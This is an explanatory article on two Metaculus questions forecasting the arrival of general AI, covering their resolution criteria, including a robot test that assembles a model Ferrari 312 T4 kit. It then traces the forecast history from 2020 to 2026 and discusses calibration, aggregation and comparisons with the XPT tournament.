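# Metaculus forecasts for general AI with a robot assembly test

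## The two questions and the model car test

Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast events and earn scores for accuracy. The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin created it. Two of its long-running questions concern the arrival of general AI, roughly a single system that can handle most kinds of tasks people can.

The weak question, Metaculus question 3479, opened on 18 January 2020 and concerns the first "weakly general" AI system. A system can meet all four of its conditions on a computer. The strong question, number 5121, opened on 23 August 2020 and drops the word "weakly". One of its four conditions, the assembly condition, requires a system with suitable robot hardware to build a physical scale model of a Formula One car from instructions. The strong question is still open, and in early December 2026 its Metaculus page, *When will the first general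 AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, showed a live estimate of April 2030.

### How a date question works

On a date question, a forecaster spreads probability over a range of dates. Metaculus' *FAQ* describes a tool that lets each forecaster combine up to five bell-shaped curves and, where the range has an open end, put some probability on dates beyond it. Three dates summarise the result. The forecast gives the event a 50% chance of happening by the median date. The dates at 25% and 75% mark the ends of the interquartile range.

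In February 2025, Metaculus gave the strong question a median date of 4 April 2030 and an interquartile range from October 2026 to April 2038. The range extends three and a half years before the median and eight years after it, because the predicted date can't be earlier than the day of the forecast but can be any time after it. About 1.7% of the probability fell after December 2199, where the scale ends.

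Those figures come from the community prediction, the site's combined forecast. Metaculus takes each person's latest forecast, orders the forecasts from oldest to newest, gives the nth a weight proportional to e^√n, and blends the weighted curves. With the 1,499 forecasters of February 2025, the newest fifty or so would carry half of the total weight, so a few dozen people updating their forecasts after a big product launch can move the median date a good deal. By default, old forecasts lapse only after a tenth of the question's lifetime, which is about eighteen years for a question that runs from 2020 to 2199.

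Forecasters don't stake money, and Metaculus leaves bots out of the aggregate by default. When the event happens, the site's administrators settle ("resolve") the question using its resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide the answer. These criteria override any background text on the question page that conflicts with them. Someone who expects "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) in 2028 by their own definition doesn't have a forecast on either question until they go through its listed criteria.

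### The conditions

The weak question's author is "Anthony", almost certainly Aguirre, on the page Anthony (2020), *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* A copy of its criteria, Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), has these four:

- The system reliably passes a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person, of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. The Loebner Prize was a chatbot contest, with a silver medal for a program that could fool the judges in typed conversation.
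- It scores at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as the Winogrande dataset. These are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. (If the trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big, what is too big?)
- It reaches the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission exam, working from images of the pages. Its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
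- It learns the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explores all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

For the strong question, the fullest version of the text is a copy on a prediction market site, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* Its four conditions are:

- The system reliably passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which participants can send text, images and audio files and the judges ask hard questions designed to expose the machine.
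- It meets the assembly condition: a 1:8 scale model of the Ferrari 312 T4, or the equivalent, put together from instructions.
- It averages at least 90% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law.
- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, on its first answer. The scoring is strict: a program counts only if it passes every test case.

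The two questions also set different general standards. The weak question's tasks should be easy for a typical college-educated person, while the strong question's tasks need only be ones that "at least some humans" can do.

Two of the weak question's conditions limit how the system learns (under ten SAT exams, under 100 hours of Atari play), and the strong question has no such limits. A system could therefore in principle satisfy the strong question but fail the weak one, for example if its developers had trained it on every published SAT exam and not on Atari games.

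Both questions also require one "unified" system. For the strong question, this means the same system must be able to explain its reasoning on the exam questions, and to report its progress aloud and identify the parts in front of it as it builds the car. The requirement is meant to exclude a bundle of specialist programs under one brand name. A car-building robot from one company and a chatbot from another would not resolve the question either, however good each is.

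Many robots pair a language model that plans with a separate network that moves the arms. Under the question's wording, this could be either a single system or two sub-systems "cobbled together". Manifold's copy adds that unity is "not really meant to be an additional capability", which suggests a lenient reading.

### When the criteria were written

The forecasting researcher Matthew Barnett opened the strong question in August 2020, but somebody rewrote its list of conditions in May 2021 or later. The present list refers to the MMLU paper, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues posted in September 2020, and to their APPS paper, which they posted in May 2021. It also specifies a "circa-2021" car kit for the assembly condition.

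They had probably finished by the summer of 2022. That year, a forecasting contest called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked its participants about "advanced AI". The XPT question had most of the same conditions as the Metaculus one but no robot test, and it looks like a shortened copy.

This affects how to read the early part of the strong question's forecast curve, because people were forecasting against a different list for at least the first nine months. The question's title has also changed. The page's web address still contains an older title, about the first "artificial general intelligence" system becoming "publicly known of".

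Metaculus later edited the text at least once. Manifold's copy has two thresholds for MMLU, a 90% average and a floor of 75% on every subject, and the floor was still in circulation in early 2025. The copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, taken on 15 March 2026, has only the average. That copy's link for the car leads to an archived web page from 9 January 2025, so an administrator must have edited the text after that day. Metaculus therefore dropped the floor, most likely between early 2025 and March 2026.

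A system can now meet the condition by scoring 91% on 56 of the subjects and 34% on the last one, because its average is exactly 90%. With four options per question, 34% is not far above guessing, and the system would have failed badly under the old text. A model with such a gap in its knowledge would be unusual in practice, so the change is more likely to keep a good model from failing because it scored in the low seventies on one subject.

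Metaculus lets only administrators edit a question once forecasting has begun, and its policy is to change the resolution terms only when necessary. All existing forecasts stay in the aggregate after an edit, including those from people who never saw the new text.

### The car

The Ferrari 312 T4 won the 1979 Formula One championship. *Ferrari 312 T4 F1 1979*, an entry in the Scalemates database for model builders, dates the kit to 2014, earlier than the condition's "circa-2021". The publisher DeAgostini first sold it as a partwork, with a few parts in each instalment, and the brands Centauria and Agora Models sold it later. Perhaps whoever wrote the condition came across the kit in 2021.

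According to Agora Models' product page for the limited-edition *1979 Ferrari 312 T4*, the model has about 450 parts, measures 55 centimetres and weighs 2.65 kilograms. The body and chassis are metal, with plastic detailing. The parts come pre-painted, and the minimum age is 14. Agora gives no building time.

The assembly guide shows the difficulty better than the part count does. Stage 1 in Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 01* covers only the front spoiler. The builder cuts out sponsor decals with scissors, soaks one in warm water for about 30 seconds until the film starts to lift, slides it into place with tweezers and dabs it dry. Before the last decal goes on, the others have to dry, which "should take several hours". Plastic glue does not stick to chrome, so the builder then scrapes the chrome off the joints with abrasive paper and a knife, without scratching the decals, and tests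 the fit before gluing.

More than a hundred stages follow. The build uses 16 types of screw, and Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 02* devotes a whole stage to a sample set for telling them apart. Near the end, Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 11* has the builder use tweezers to tidy flexible cables and clear tubes around the cockpit. If a rear wing part does not fit its slot, Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 12* advises widening the slot slightly with the tip of a knife.

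The kit also has faults that no guide mentions. In the forum thread *Deaugostini ( Centauria ) Ferrari 312T4*, the hobbyist Tom Spiro (2021) found the tyre rubber very hard. The suspension screws seated so badly that they needed "a lot of force and some heat", and they still had some play afterwards.

The model car's mix of parts is difficult for a robot. Small rigid parts are the easiest, but wet decals, soft tubes and sticky joints change shape while the robot handles them, and a badly cut screw hole requires it to judge how much force is too much. The build is also long, so an early mistake, such as a bracket glued in crooked, may only show up dozens of stages later.

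### Reading the assembly condition

The condition requires "general robotic capabilities", and assembling the model car is one example of them. A production line engineered for this one kit would presumably not meet the condition, although a video of it building the car once would look much the same as a video of a general-purpose robot doing so.

The system must work "autonomously, when equipped with appropriate actuators", which are the motors and grippers that turn commands into movement. The phrase makes this a test of software, so the AI's developer does not have to build the robot and can use the best robot hands on the market. But if even the best gripper cannot hold a decal without tearing it, a demonstration has to wait for better hardware, however capable the software is.

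"Human-readable instructions" presumably means something like Agora's booklet. Much of the booklet's information is in photographs, with yellow circles around the holes that must line up, so the system has to read pictures as well as text. The phrase excludes a build that works only from a hand-coded list of arm movements, but a developer could still train a robot on the same kit for a year, in simulation and on real parts, before giving it the booklet.

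The wording "or the equivalent of a" allows the most leeway, because it doesn't specify how another object must be equivalent to the model car. A flat-pack wardrobe has far fewer parts and needs far less precision. A gearbox might have as many parts as the car but no soft ones. Someone at Metaculus would have to decide whether 200 parts are enough, or whether the object needs glue and decals.

"A single demonstration of this ability, or a sufficiently similar demonstration" meets the condition. There is no required success rate, so a robot that failed on 49 cars and assembled the fiftieth would pass. The wording also makes two allowances, since the robot may assemble something equivalent to the car, and the demonstration need only be sufficiently similar to that assembly.

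The wording contains no time limit, no cap on attempts and no rule about human help beyond the word "autonomously". That word surely rules out a person steering the arms by remote control. It is much less clear about a technician who opens the parts bags, refills the glue or picks a dropped screw off the floor. Nor is there any standard for "satisfactorily". Would a car with wrinkled decals and a wobbly suspension count? (Spiro's suspension wobbled, and he is human.)

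For the Turing test, the criteria name the Metaculus administrators as judges of whether the test was well designed. The assembly condition names nobody, so the general rules apply. Manifold's copy lists three routes to resolution, and the first to be completed counts:

1. a direct demonstration of one system meeting all the criteria;
2. a "confident credible statement by its developers" that an existing system can meet them;
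3. a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing.

On a literal reading, the developers' route could let the question resolve once a reputable laboratory announced that its model can build the car, even if no one had run the test. It is unclear whether administrators would accept such an announcement for the physical test. Metaculus could also annul the question if careful readers turned out to have understood its terms differently, in which case there would be no resolution date.

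The resolution date is the day the public first learns of the system and its abilities, even if the decision comes months later.

### When the robot test delays the answer

All four conditions must hold, so the question cannot resolve before the last of them falls. If T stands for the date on which a system first meets a condition, then

T(strong) = the latest of T(Turing), T(car), T(MMLU) and T(APPS).

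The requirement that a single system meet every condition can delay resolution further if different systems are the first to meet different conditions. Leaving that aside, the assembly condition delays resolution only if it is the last to be met, and the delay is the time since the previous condition was met. If a robot builds the model car in 2028 and no system passes the Turing test until 2031, the assembly condition causes no delay.

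Forecasters do not know the order in advance, so they have to work with probabilities. The following numbers are invented. Suppose the chance of meeting each condition by 2030 is 70% for the Turing test, 100% for MMLU, 95% for APPS and 50% for the car. The chance of having all four depends on how the conditions hang together:

| How the conditions are related | All four conditions | Without the car |
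|---|---|---|
| Successes coincide as much as possible | 50% | 70% |
| Independent | 33% | 67% |
| Successes coincide as little as possible | 15% | 65% |

The chance of meeting all four conditions can't exceed the smallest single chance, so the highest possible figure is 50%. The lowest is 15%, which is 100% minus the sum of the chances of failure (30 + 0 + 5 + 50 = 85). If the conditions are independent, the chance is 0.70 × 1.00 × 0.95 × 0.50, or about 33%. The real chance is probably between 33% and 50%, since the same advances in AI would help with several conditions at once.

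In this example, adding the robot test moves the median date past 2030 in all but the most favourable case, where the chance by 2030 reaches 50%. Without the test, the chance by 2030 is well above 50% in every row, so the median date falls before then.

If the Turing test instead has the 50% chance and the model car test the 70%, the chance of meeting all four conditions is still 33%, assuming they are independent. But removing the model car test now raises that chance only to 48%, less than half the increase with the original numbers, when it rose to 67%. The community prediction on the strong question is a single curve for all four conditions together, so readers can't tell from it which condition the forecasters think will be met last.

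Comparing the strong question with the weak one does not isolate the effect of the robot test either. The gap between their median forecast dates, taken on the same day, also reflects the strong question's longer and more adversarial Turing test, its two different benchmarks and its lack of a Montezuma's Revenge requirement. The XPT question comes closer to a fair comparison because it keeps most of the strong question's conditions but leaves out the model car.

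## The forecasts from 2020 to 2024

Both median dates moved much earlier between 2020 and 2024, but not steadily. The weak question's median began near 2050, fell to 2032 within months, rose to 2047 in 2021 and had fallen to 2026 by the end of 2024. The strong question's median was 2045 in April 2022 and 2031 in December 2024.

### The dates

Most of the dated readings come from blog posts and forum comments that happened to record them. The blogger Scott Alexander reported the weak question's forecast in *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) and *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022). On the Effective Altruism Forum, commenters under Leong's *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) recalled older values, and a reply to Gaensbauer's *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* (2022) gave quartiles for both questions. Another blogger logged the weak question's forecasts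 as a running joke about the apocalypse in *The end of the world is getting nearer* (2022).

The later readings come from Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023), The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* and the Metaculus page for the weak AGI question. Interquartile ranges are in brackets where recorded.

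| Date of reading | Weak question | Strong question | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | not yet open | – | The Decoder |
| August 2020 | 2032 | – | – | Leong, comments |
| November 2020 | 2032 | – | – | Leong, comments |
| 8 February 2021 | 2036 (2029–2059) | – | – | *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – | – | Leong, comments |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | – | – | Leong |
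| 20 April 2022 | 2032 (2026–2044) | 2045 (2032–2067) | 13 years | Gaensbauer, reply |
| 19 June 2022 | January 2029 | – | – | *The end of the world is getting nearer* |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | 12 years | Hadshar |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 | – | – | *The end of the world is getting nearer* |
| 24 March 2023 | about 2025 | about 2033 | about 8 years | Leong |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | just under 6 years | The Decoder |
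| December 2024 | October 2026 (September 2025–May 2029) | 2031 (lower quartile 2027) | 4 to 5 years | Metaculus, 80,000 Hours |

The strong question's first year and a half is the least documented part of its history. A commenter on Leong's 2023 post plotted the forecast over time, showing that it rose gradually through 2021 and then dropped.

The Decoder also reported that the forecasts "a year ago" were October 2042 for the weak question and mid-2057 for the strong one. Those dates can't be right for July 2022, because the blogger's log lists March 2029 for the weak question that month. They fit early April 2022, so The Decoder may have read the curves a few months too early. If so, the forecast for the strong question was near 2057 before that spring and then fell to 2045. This agrees with the World Economic Forum's *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (2023),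 which reports that the spring's breakthroughs shortened the timeline "by about a decade".

### What came before the large moves

The weak question's forecast moved from near 2050 in its first readings to 2032 in August 2020. OpenAI's announcement of its language model GPT-3 that spring, between those readings, may have caused the change. But the question began with only about 20 forecasters, so a handful of new ones could also have caused it.

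The forecast date moved later in 2021, which puzzled people afterwards. One commenter under Leong's 2022 post wondered whether forecasters had become discouraged because no GPT-4 had appeared. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, looking at a similar shift in the strong question, remembered 2021 as a year full of research showing that bigger models keep getting better, which should have moved the date earlier.

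In April 2022 the forecast for the weak question fell from about 2042 to 2032 in a couple of weeks. Three results had just come out: OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, Google's language model PaLM, and Chinchilla, a DeepMind paper which showed that developers had been training their models inefficiently. The timing is consistent with these results causing the drop, but Alexander doubted in *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* that they were big enough to explain it. He could think of four or five equally exciting results from the previous decade, yet the predicted wait had halved after these three.

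Alexander also suspected that a post on the forum Less Wrong, which many of Metaculus's AI forecasters read, had influenced the forecasts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, had published the exceptionally gloomy post early that month. Alexander worried about an information cascade, in which people adopt each other's alarm and then count it as fresh evidence.

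New forecasters could also have caused much of the drop. Basil Halperin noted in a comment on Leong's post that the number of forecasters had risen from 284 to 354 in a month. If those 70 newcomers made the 70 newest forecasts, Metaculus's current weighting formula would give them about 87% of the total weight. The median could then have fallen by years even if no earlier forecaster had changed their prediction.

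The best evidence of why the forecasts changed concerns Gato, a DeepMind network from May 2022 that could chat, play Atari games and control a robot arm. The forecast for the weak question moved from early 2032 in late April to January 2029 in mid-June. One of its forecasters, David Johnston, explained his own revision in the comments on Jotto999's *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022). His main doubt had been whether anyone would bother to combine language and game playing in one system. Gato did that, and he moved his date from 2034 to 2026. Johnston was replying to another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had argued that the Metaculus forecast should have moved earlier because Gato only combined components that others had already published.

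ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 hardly changed the median forecast for the weak question. Nine days later it was 30 October 2027, compared with 2028 at the end of October. After GPT-4's release in March 2023, the median was about 2025 for the weak question and about 2033 for the strong one. The strong question's median was seven years earlier than in October, but both launches happened during those five months, so the change can't be attributed to either. A commenter on Leong's 2023 post thought public access was what mattered. He wrote that before people could try the models themselves, AGI news had sounded like the hype around crypto scams.

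The forecast dates then stopped getting earlier. The forecast for the strong question was 2031 in both July 2023 and December 2024, and over the same period the forecast for the weak question moved later by nine months.

### "50 years away in 2020"

According to a popular summary of this history, forecasters in 2020 thought AGI was 50 years away. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, writes in a chart caption that the "mean estimate" fell from 50 years to five in four years, but in the text it gives a "median of 50 years away as recently as 2020".

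The number probably comes from a chart by the investment firm ARK Invest. The version in *Big Ideas 2024* (2024) falls from 80 years to 50, 34, 18 and finally 8, and marks the arrivals of GPT-3, Google's LaMDA 2, ChatGPT and GPT-4. In its note, ARK describes the benchmark from the strong question, including the model car, but says it derived part of the line from forecasts on "a weaker benchmark", presumably the weak question. The 80-year figure must be one of the derived values, since the strong question opened after GPT-3 came out. The 50-year figure may be another.

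The "50 years" figure is for the strong question and is at least partly extrapolated. ARK doesn't say whether it is a mean or a median. ARK calls the 80-year figure an "average", which could mean daily medians averaged over time.

The mean and median can differ a lot when a forecast has a long tail. In February 2021, *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* reported that the weak question's median was 15 years away, with a 10% chance of more than a century. Together with the quartiles, this implies a mean of at least 21 years, and probably well above 30. The only recorded medians for 2020 are for the weak question, at about 30 years away early in the year and 12 years away in August.

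### Could forecasters have seen the revisions coming?

A long run of revisions in one direction is a bad sign for a forecast. A well-calibrated forecaster's probability that an event happens by a fixed date must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to give next month. If they expect to raise it on average, they already have a reason to raise it now. Yudkowsky made this complaint about the weak question in 2022, when he described watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions".

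The usual reply is that revisions can mostly go in one direction and still satisfy the rule, which only constrains their average. A comment on *Is Metaculus slow to update?* gives the example of a forecaster tracking the chance that a ten-sided die, rolled once a day for ten days, will land on zero at least once. The chance starts at 65%. Each day without a zero lowers it, first to 61%, then to 57%, and eventually to 10% before the last roll. The next revision is nearly always downward, but the forecaster has made no mistake, because the rare upward revision goes to 100%, which is large enough to balance the small declines.

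By the same logic, the median forecast for AGI should move slowly later in quiet months and suddenly earlier after breakthroughs. The forecasts in 2021 and 2022 roughly followed this pattern, but the sizes of the changes fit less well. A forecaster who sees the same chance of success every year moves the median one year later per year, while the median for the weak question moved eleven years later in eight months.

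The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that a forecaster should never think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double. The weak question's chance of resolving before 2029 doubled from about 25% in February 2021 to about 50% in June 2022. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster could see a doubling like this up to half the time. The strong question's chance for the early 2030s also doubled between April 2022 and July 2023, but largely because of the same news, so it hardly counts as separate evidence against the forecasters.

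The forecast dates also moved later at times. One commenter in the argument over Yudkowsky's remark predicted that, at some point in the next three years, the "general AI" median would drop by five years, and also that it would rise by five. Both happened within months. The median was June 2036 at one point in July 2022 and July 2043 in September, dates that fit only the strong question. Jotto999's more basic objection was that Yudkowsky had submitted no forecasts that anyone could score.

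*Is Metaculus slow to update?* also tested for momentum directly, by checking on about 1,000 yes-or-no questions whether a rise one day made a rise the next day more likely. Overall, it made one less likely, and small moves tended to reverse. The questions with the most forecasters showed slight momentum, with a correlation of perhaps 0.1. Both AGI questions have many forecasters, but the test didn't cover questions whose answer is a date.

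If the trend does reveal an error, forecasters may have updated too far rather than too slowly. A comment on *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* suggests that people may be updating repeatedly on information that isn't independent. PaLM, Gato, ChatGPT and GPT-4 were all evidence that large neural networks work better than expected, and a crowd that treated them as four independent pieces of evidence would have moved too far. The standstill after mid-2023 is compatible with this explanation.

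### Metaculus's record on AI questions

Neither question has an outcome yet, so the next best evidence of the forecasts' accuracy is Metaculus's record on other AI questions. In 2021 a volunteer researcher collected data on all 259 of them. For each one, he took the community prediction a quarter of the way through the question's lifetime, before the answer became obvious, and compared it with the outcome if there was one.

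On 41 questions about whether a development would happen by a deadline, the forecasts implied that about 17 would happen, and 11 did. If the forecasts had been well calibrated and the questions independent, a total that low would occur only 2.5% of the time. AI developments aren't independent, so the result is weaker evidence of poor calibration than that figure implies. Another sixteen questions asked for a number. Eight of the answers showed faster progress than forecast and eight showed slower progress, but only two fell inside the forecasts' interquartile range, where about half should have been.

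Date questions were harder to judge. Six of the seven that had resolved did so early, but long-running questions that have already resolved are bound to look early. Forecasters had given five date questions at least a 75% chance of resolving by then, and only two had.

The volunteer found weak evidence that forecasters expected too much progress. His deadline questions ran for a median of 77 days, so they show little about forecasts made decades ahead.

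Later measures of Metaculus's accuracy are no more favorable. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. *Exploring Metaculus' community predictions* reports a score of 0.126 across all questions and 0.237 on artificial intelligence, which is barely better than 0.25. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compares Metaculus with a simple formula that extrapolates from past frequencies. Metaculus beat the formula by 0.88 points on 56 AI questions and by 1.25 on all 1,373. He notes that the AI questions may simply be harder.

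### What the gap shows

On 20 April 2022, the strong question's median date was 13 years after the weak one's. The robot test is only one of the differences between the questions, so the 13 years may not all be time that forecasters allowed for robots to catch up.

The gap is also very noisy. It was about seven years at one point in July 2022 and around 14 in September, though the prospects of a robot building a model car can't have worsened that much in two months. The gap later shrank partly because both dates were getting closer. Measured from the day of the forecast, the strong date was a little over twice as far off as the weak one in April 2022 and more than three times as far off in December 2024.

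The XPT, the forecasting contest of 2022, allows a better test. Its question on advanced AI kept the strong question's three computer-based conditions and replaced the robot with Montezuma's Revenge. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the contest's organisers, these were the median dates when it closed on 31 October 2022:

| Group | Question | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Weak | 2028 |
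| Metaculus | Strong, with robot | 2040 |
| XPT experts | XPT, no robot | 2046 |
| XPT superforecasters | XPT, no robot | 2060 |

Superforecasters are people with an excellent record on short-range questions, mostly about geopolitics. The experts included specialists in nuclear and biological risk as well as AI, though the median forecast among the nine AI specialists was also 2046.

Nobody asked the Metaculus forecasters the XPT question. If they had answered 2035, replacing the robot with the Atari game would have moved their forecast five years earlier, from 2040. The experts' forecast would then be 11 years later than theirs, and the superforecasters' 25 years later. Any other answer would change all three numbers by the same amount, so the difference between crowds would still exceed the effect of the robot by six years for the experts and 20 for the superforecasters.

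The choice of forecasters made a larger difference to the forecast date (20 years) than the robot test did (six years). The six-year difference is probably much less reliable, because only about two dozen experts answered and their answers ranged from 2029 to 2097.

The XPT question had no robot test, so 80,000 Hours is wrong to write that the superforecasters used "the same definition as Metaculus". This mistake is common. The 80,000 Hours table also applies the label to Samotsvety, a forecasting group whose definition, as Hadshar quotes it, was only a hard Turing test. The mistake hides how much the superforecasters and Metaculus disagreed. The superforecasters gave a date 20 years later, even though Hadshar considers their list of conditions easier.

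### Exact criteria or a general idea of AGI

All of this assumes that forecasters answer the question as written, and people have argued about whether they do since before the strong question opened. In 2020, while Barnett was still collecting comments on his draft, one forum user said that nobody knew how many forecasters had read the fine print of the weak question. Another replied that Metaculus regulars are used to checking where a question's wording differs from its intent. A third later said they expected forecasters to give the exact criteria quite a bit of weight, and complained that people who cite the forecast read more into "AGI" than those criteria support.

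Johnston's reasoning about Gato supports the careful-reader view because it depended on the requirement of a single system. The XPT superforecasters' answers support it too. They gave a 50% chance that the listed conditions would be met by 2060, but when a follow-up survey defined AGI as AI that can fully replace human labour, they gave it only a 13% chance by 2070. They evidently saw a large difference between passing the tests and having AGI in the ordinary sense.

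Alexander wrongly describes the robot test as assembling a Lego set, and The Decoder wrongly describes it as assembling a car.

The forecasts also conflict. In March 2023 a commenter under Leong's post cited a third Metaculus question, where the forecast was 42.6 months from weak AGI to superintelligence. Adding that to the weak question's date puts superintelligence around the end of 2028, about four years before the strong question's median date for a system that can build a model car. Four years is a large gap to explain by the fact that different people answer each question and medians don't add up exactly. A reply in *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice?* called a similar mismatch an inconsistency that others had already pointed out at least twice.

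The strong question's forecast date moved seven years earlier between October 2022 and March 2023, which fits either view. ChatGPT and GPT-4 can't handle physical objects, so if forecasters had expected the model car to be the last condition met, better chatbots alone should have moved the date very little. Forecasters may have thought the Turing test would come last, or expected language models to speed up robotics, or they may have been forecasting "AGI" without giving the car much thought.

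## The forecasts in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the forecasts changed direction and began moving later. The strong question's median date went from 4 April 2030 in February 2025 to November 2033 in January 2026. It moved earlier again in 2026, mostly within a few weeks that summer. The weak question's date went from December 2026 to June 2028, then back to September 2027.

Most of the readings below come from stored copies of Metaculus pages. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* has a copy from 26 February 2026, and two other pages on the same site have copies from March 2026. Two readings come from *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode that Rob Wiblin recorded in late January 2026. Interquartile ranges are in brackets where recorded.

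| Date of reading | Weak question | Strong question | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2024 | 11 December 2026 (September 2025–October 2029) | – | Metaculus |
| Start of 2025 | – | July 2031 | Wiblin |
| 22 February 2025 | – | 4 April 2030 (October 2026–April 2038) | Metaculus |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 (December 2025–May 2030) | – | Metaculus |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 (January 2026–June 2030) | – | Metaculus |
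| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028–June 2045) | Metaculus |
| Late January 2026 | – | November 2033 | Wiblin |
| 26 February 2026 | – | April 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| 20 March 2026 | 11 April 2028 | August 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 (November 2026–March 2032) | February 2033 (March 2029–June 2041) | Metaculus |
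| Late July 2026 | 3 September 2027 (September 2026–November 2029) | 8 November 2030 (March 2028–October 2036) | Metaculus |
| Early December 2026 | – | April 2030 | Metaculus |

### Two figures for early 2025

Wiblin's median of July 2031 and the stored page's median of April 2030 are fifteen months apart, but both are probably right. 80,000 Hours also reported 2031 for December 2024, so the median seems to have moved forward by more than a year, to an earlier date, during January and February 2025.

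Excitement about AGI was high in early 2025. OpenAI had just introduced o1 and o3, the first "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in January 2025 that the company now knew how to build AGI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who was usually more cautious, said AGI was three to five years away.

The size of the reversal depends on the starting point. Wiblin counts from July 2031 and calls the change to November 2033 a 2.5-year extension, though it is two years and four months. The change from the February low is three years and seven months.

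### Dates and waiting times

A median date can move later while the wait gets shorter. In February 2025 the strong question's median was 5.1 years away. By late July 2026 the date was seven months later, but only 4.3 years away. On four days there are readings for both questions:

| Date of reading | Years to weak median | Years to strong median | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | 2.0 | 7.6 | 5.6 |
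| 20 March 2026 | 2.1 | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| 20 June 2026 | 2.0 | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| Late July 2026 | 1.1 | 4.3 | 3.2 |

For early 2025, the gap between the weak and strong questions has to be calculated from forecasts recorded on different days. The weak question's forecast was December 2026, which is 4.6 years before the strong question's July 2031 forecast and 3.3 years before its April 2030 forecast.

The weak question's median date was also two years away in December 2024. It got as close as 1.6 years away in August 2025, but by June 2026 it was two years away again, so the date had moved about eighteen months later since December 2024.

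Between October 2025 and late July 2026, the waits forecast for the weak and strong questions shrank by a similar proportion. The gap between them narrowed by more than two years, but the strong question's wait was nearly four times the weak question's at both times. Expecting all AI progress to go almost twice as fast would have produced much the same change, so the narrower gap doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters had become less worried about the robot test.

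Forecasters also became less uncertain. The strong question's interquartile range was almost 17 years wide in October 2025, 12 years in June 2026 and 8.5 years in late July. Between October and June the median moved only four months earlier while the 75th-percentile date moved four years earlier, so forecasters were giving less weight to very late dates well before the median fell.

### How a median moves when nothing happens

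The median forecast moves later as time passes without a general AI, even if forecasters learn nothing else, because the probability they gave to dates that have now passed has to shift to later dates.

Imagine a forecast as 100 equally likely dates in order, with the median between the 50th and the 51st. Once the first 25 dates have passed without the event, 75 are left, and the middle one of those is the 63rd on the original list. In general, if a share L of the probability has lapsed, the new median is the date by which the old forecast gave a probability of

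(1 + L) / 2.

On 21 December 2024, the forecast gave the weak question a 25% chance of resolving by 10 September 2025. When that day passed without a resolution, L was 0.25, and the new median was the date by which the old forecast gave a 62.5% chance. A straight line between the old median, 11 December 2026, and the old 75% date, 5 October 2029, puts the new median in early May 2028.

Another Metaculus reading from the same month has a median of October 2026 and a 75% date of May 2029, which together give the end of January 2028. Both results are probably slightly too late, because forecasters assign less probability to later years.

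The weak question's actual median was 17 October 2027 at the end of October 2025 and 11 April 2028 in March 2026. Forecasters had given some probability to dates that passed in between, and the loss of that probability can therefore account for the whole shift, without any loss of confidence in AI.

Between December 2024 and June 2026, the median forecast moved eighteen months later, to June 2028. The passage of time without general AI arriving can account for more than all of that shift. The December 2024 forecast gave about a 40% chance of general AI by June 2026. Ruling out those dates, with no other change, would have moved the median to March 2029, nine months later than the actual median. Forecasters had apparently come to expect slightly faster progress, even though their median date moved later.

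This shift does not seem to happen automatically. In July 2025, Metaculus still had 0.1% of the weak question's probability on dates before March 2020. If forecasters have to move probability off past dates themselves, the median will move late and unevenly, as they return to the question. Some of the probability in the lower quartile may also have been on dates that had already passed at the time of the reading, which would make the calculation less exact.

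Three of the weak question's 25% dates have passed without the event happening: 10 September 2025 from the December 2024 forecast, 9 January 2026 from the August 2025 forecast and 23 September 2026 from the July 2026 forecast. The periods between each forecast and its 25% date barely overlap, so if each forecast was well calibrated, the chance of the event not happening in any of them was about 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42%. The misses are therefore only weak evidence of poor calibration.

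For the strong question, the same method gives only an upper bound. In February 2025, the forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) gave a 25% chance of general AI by 10 October 2026, so less than a quarter of the probability had lapsed by January 2026. The new median could therefore be no later than the old forecast's 62.5% date, which is April 2034 by straight-line interpolation. The actual median, November 2033, is within that bound.

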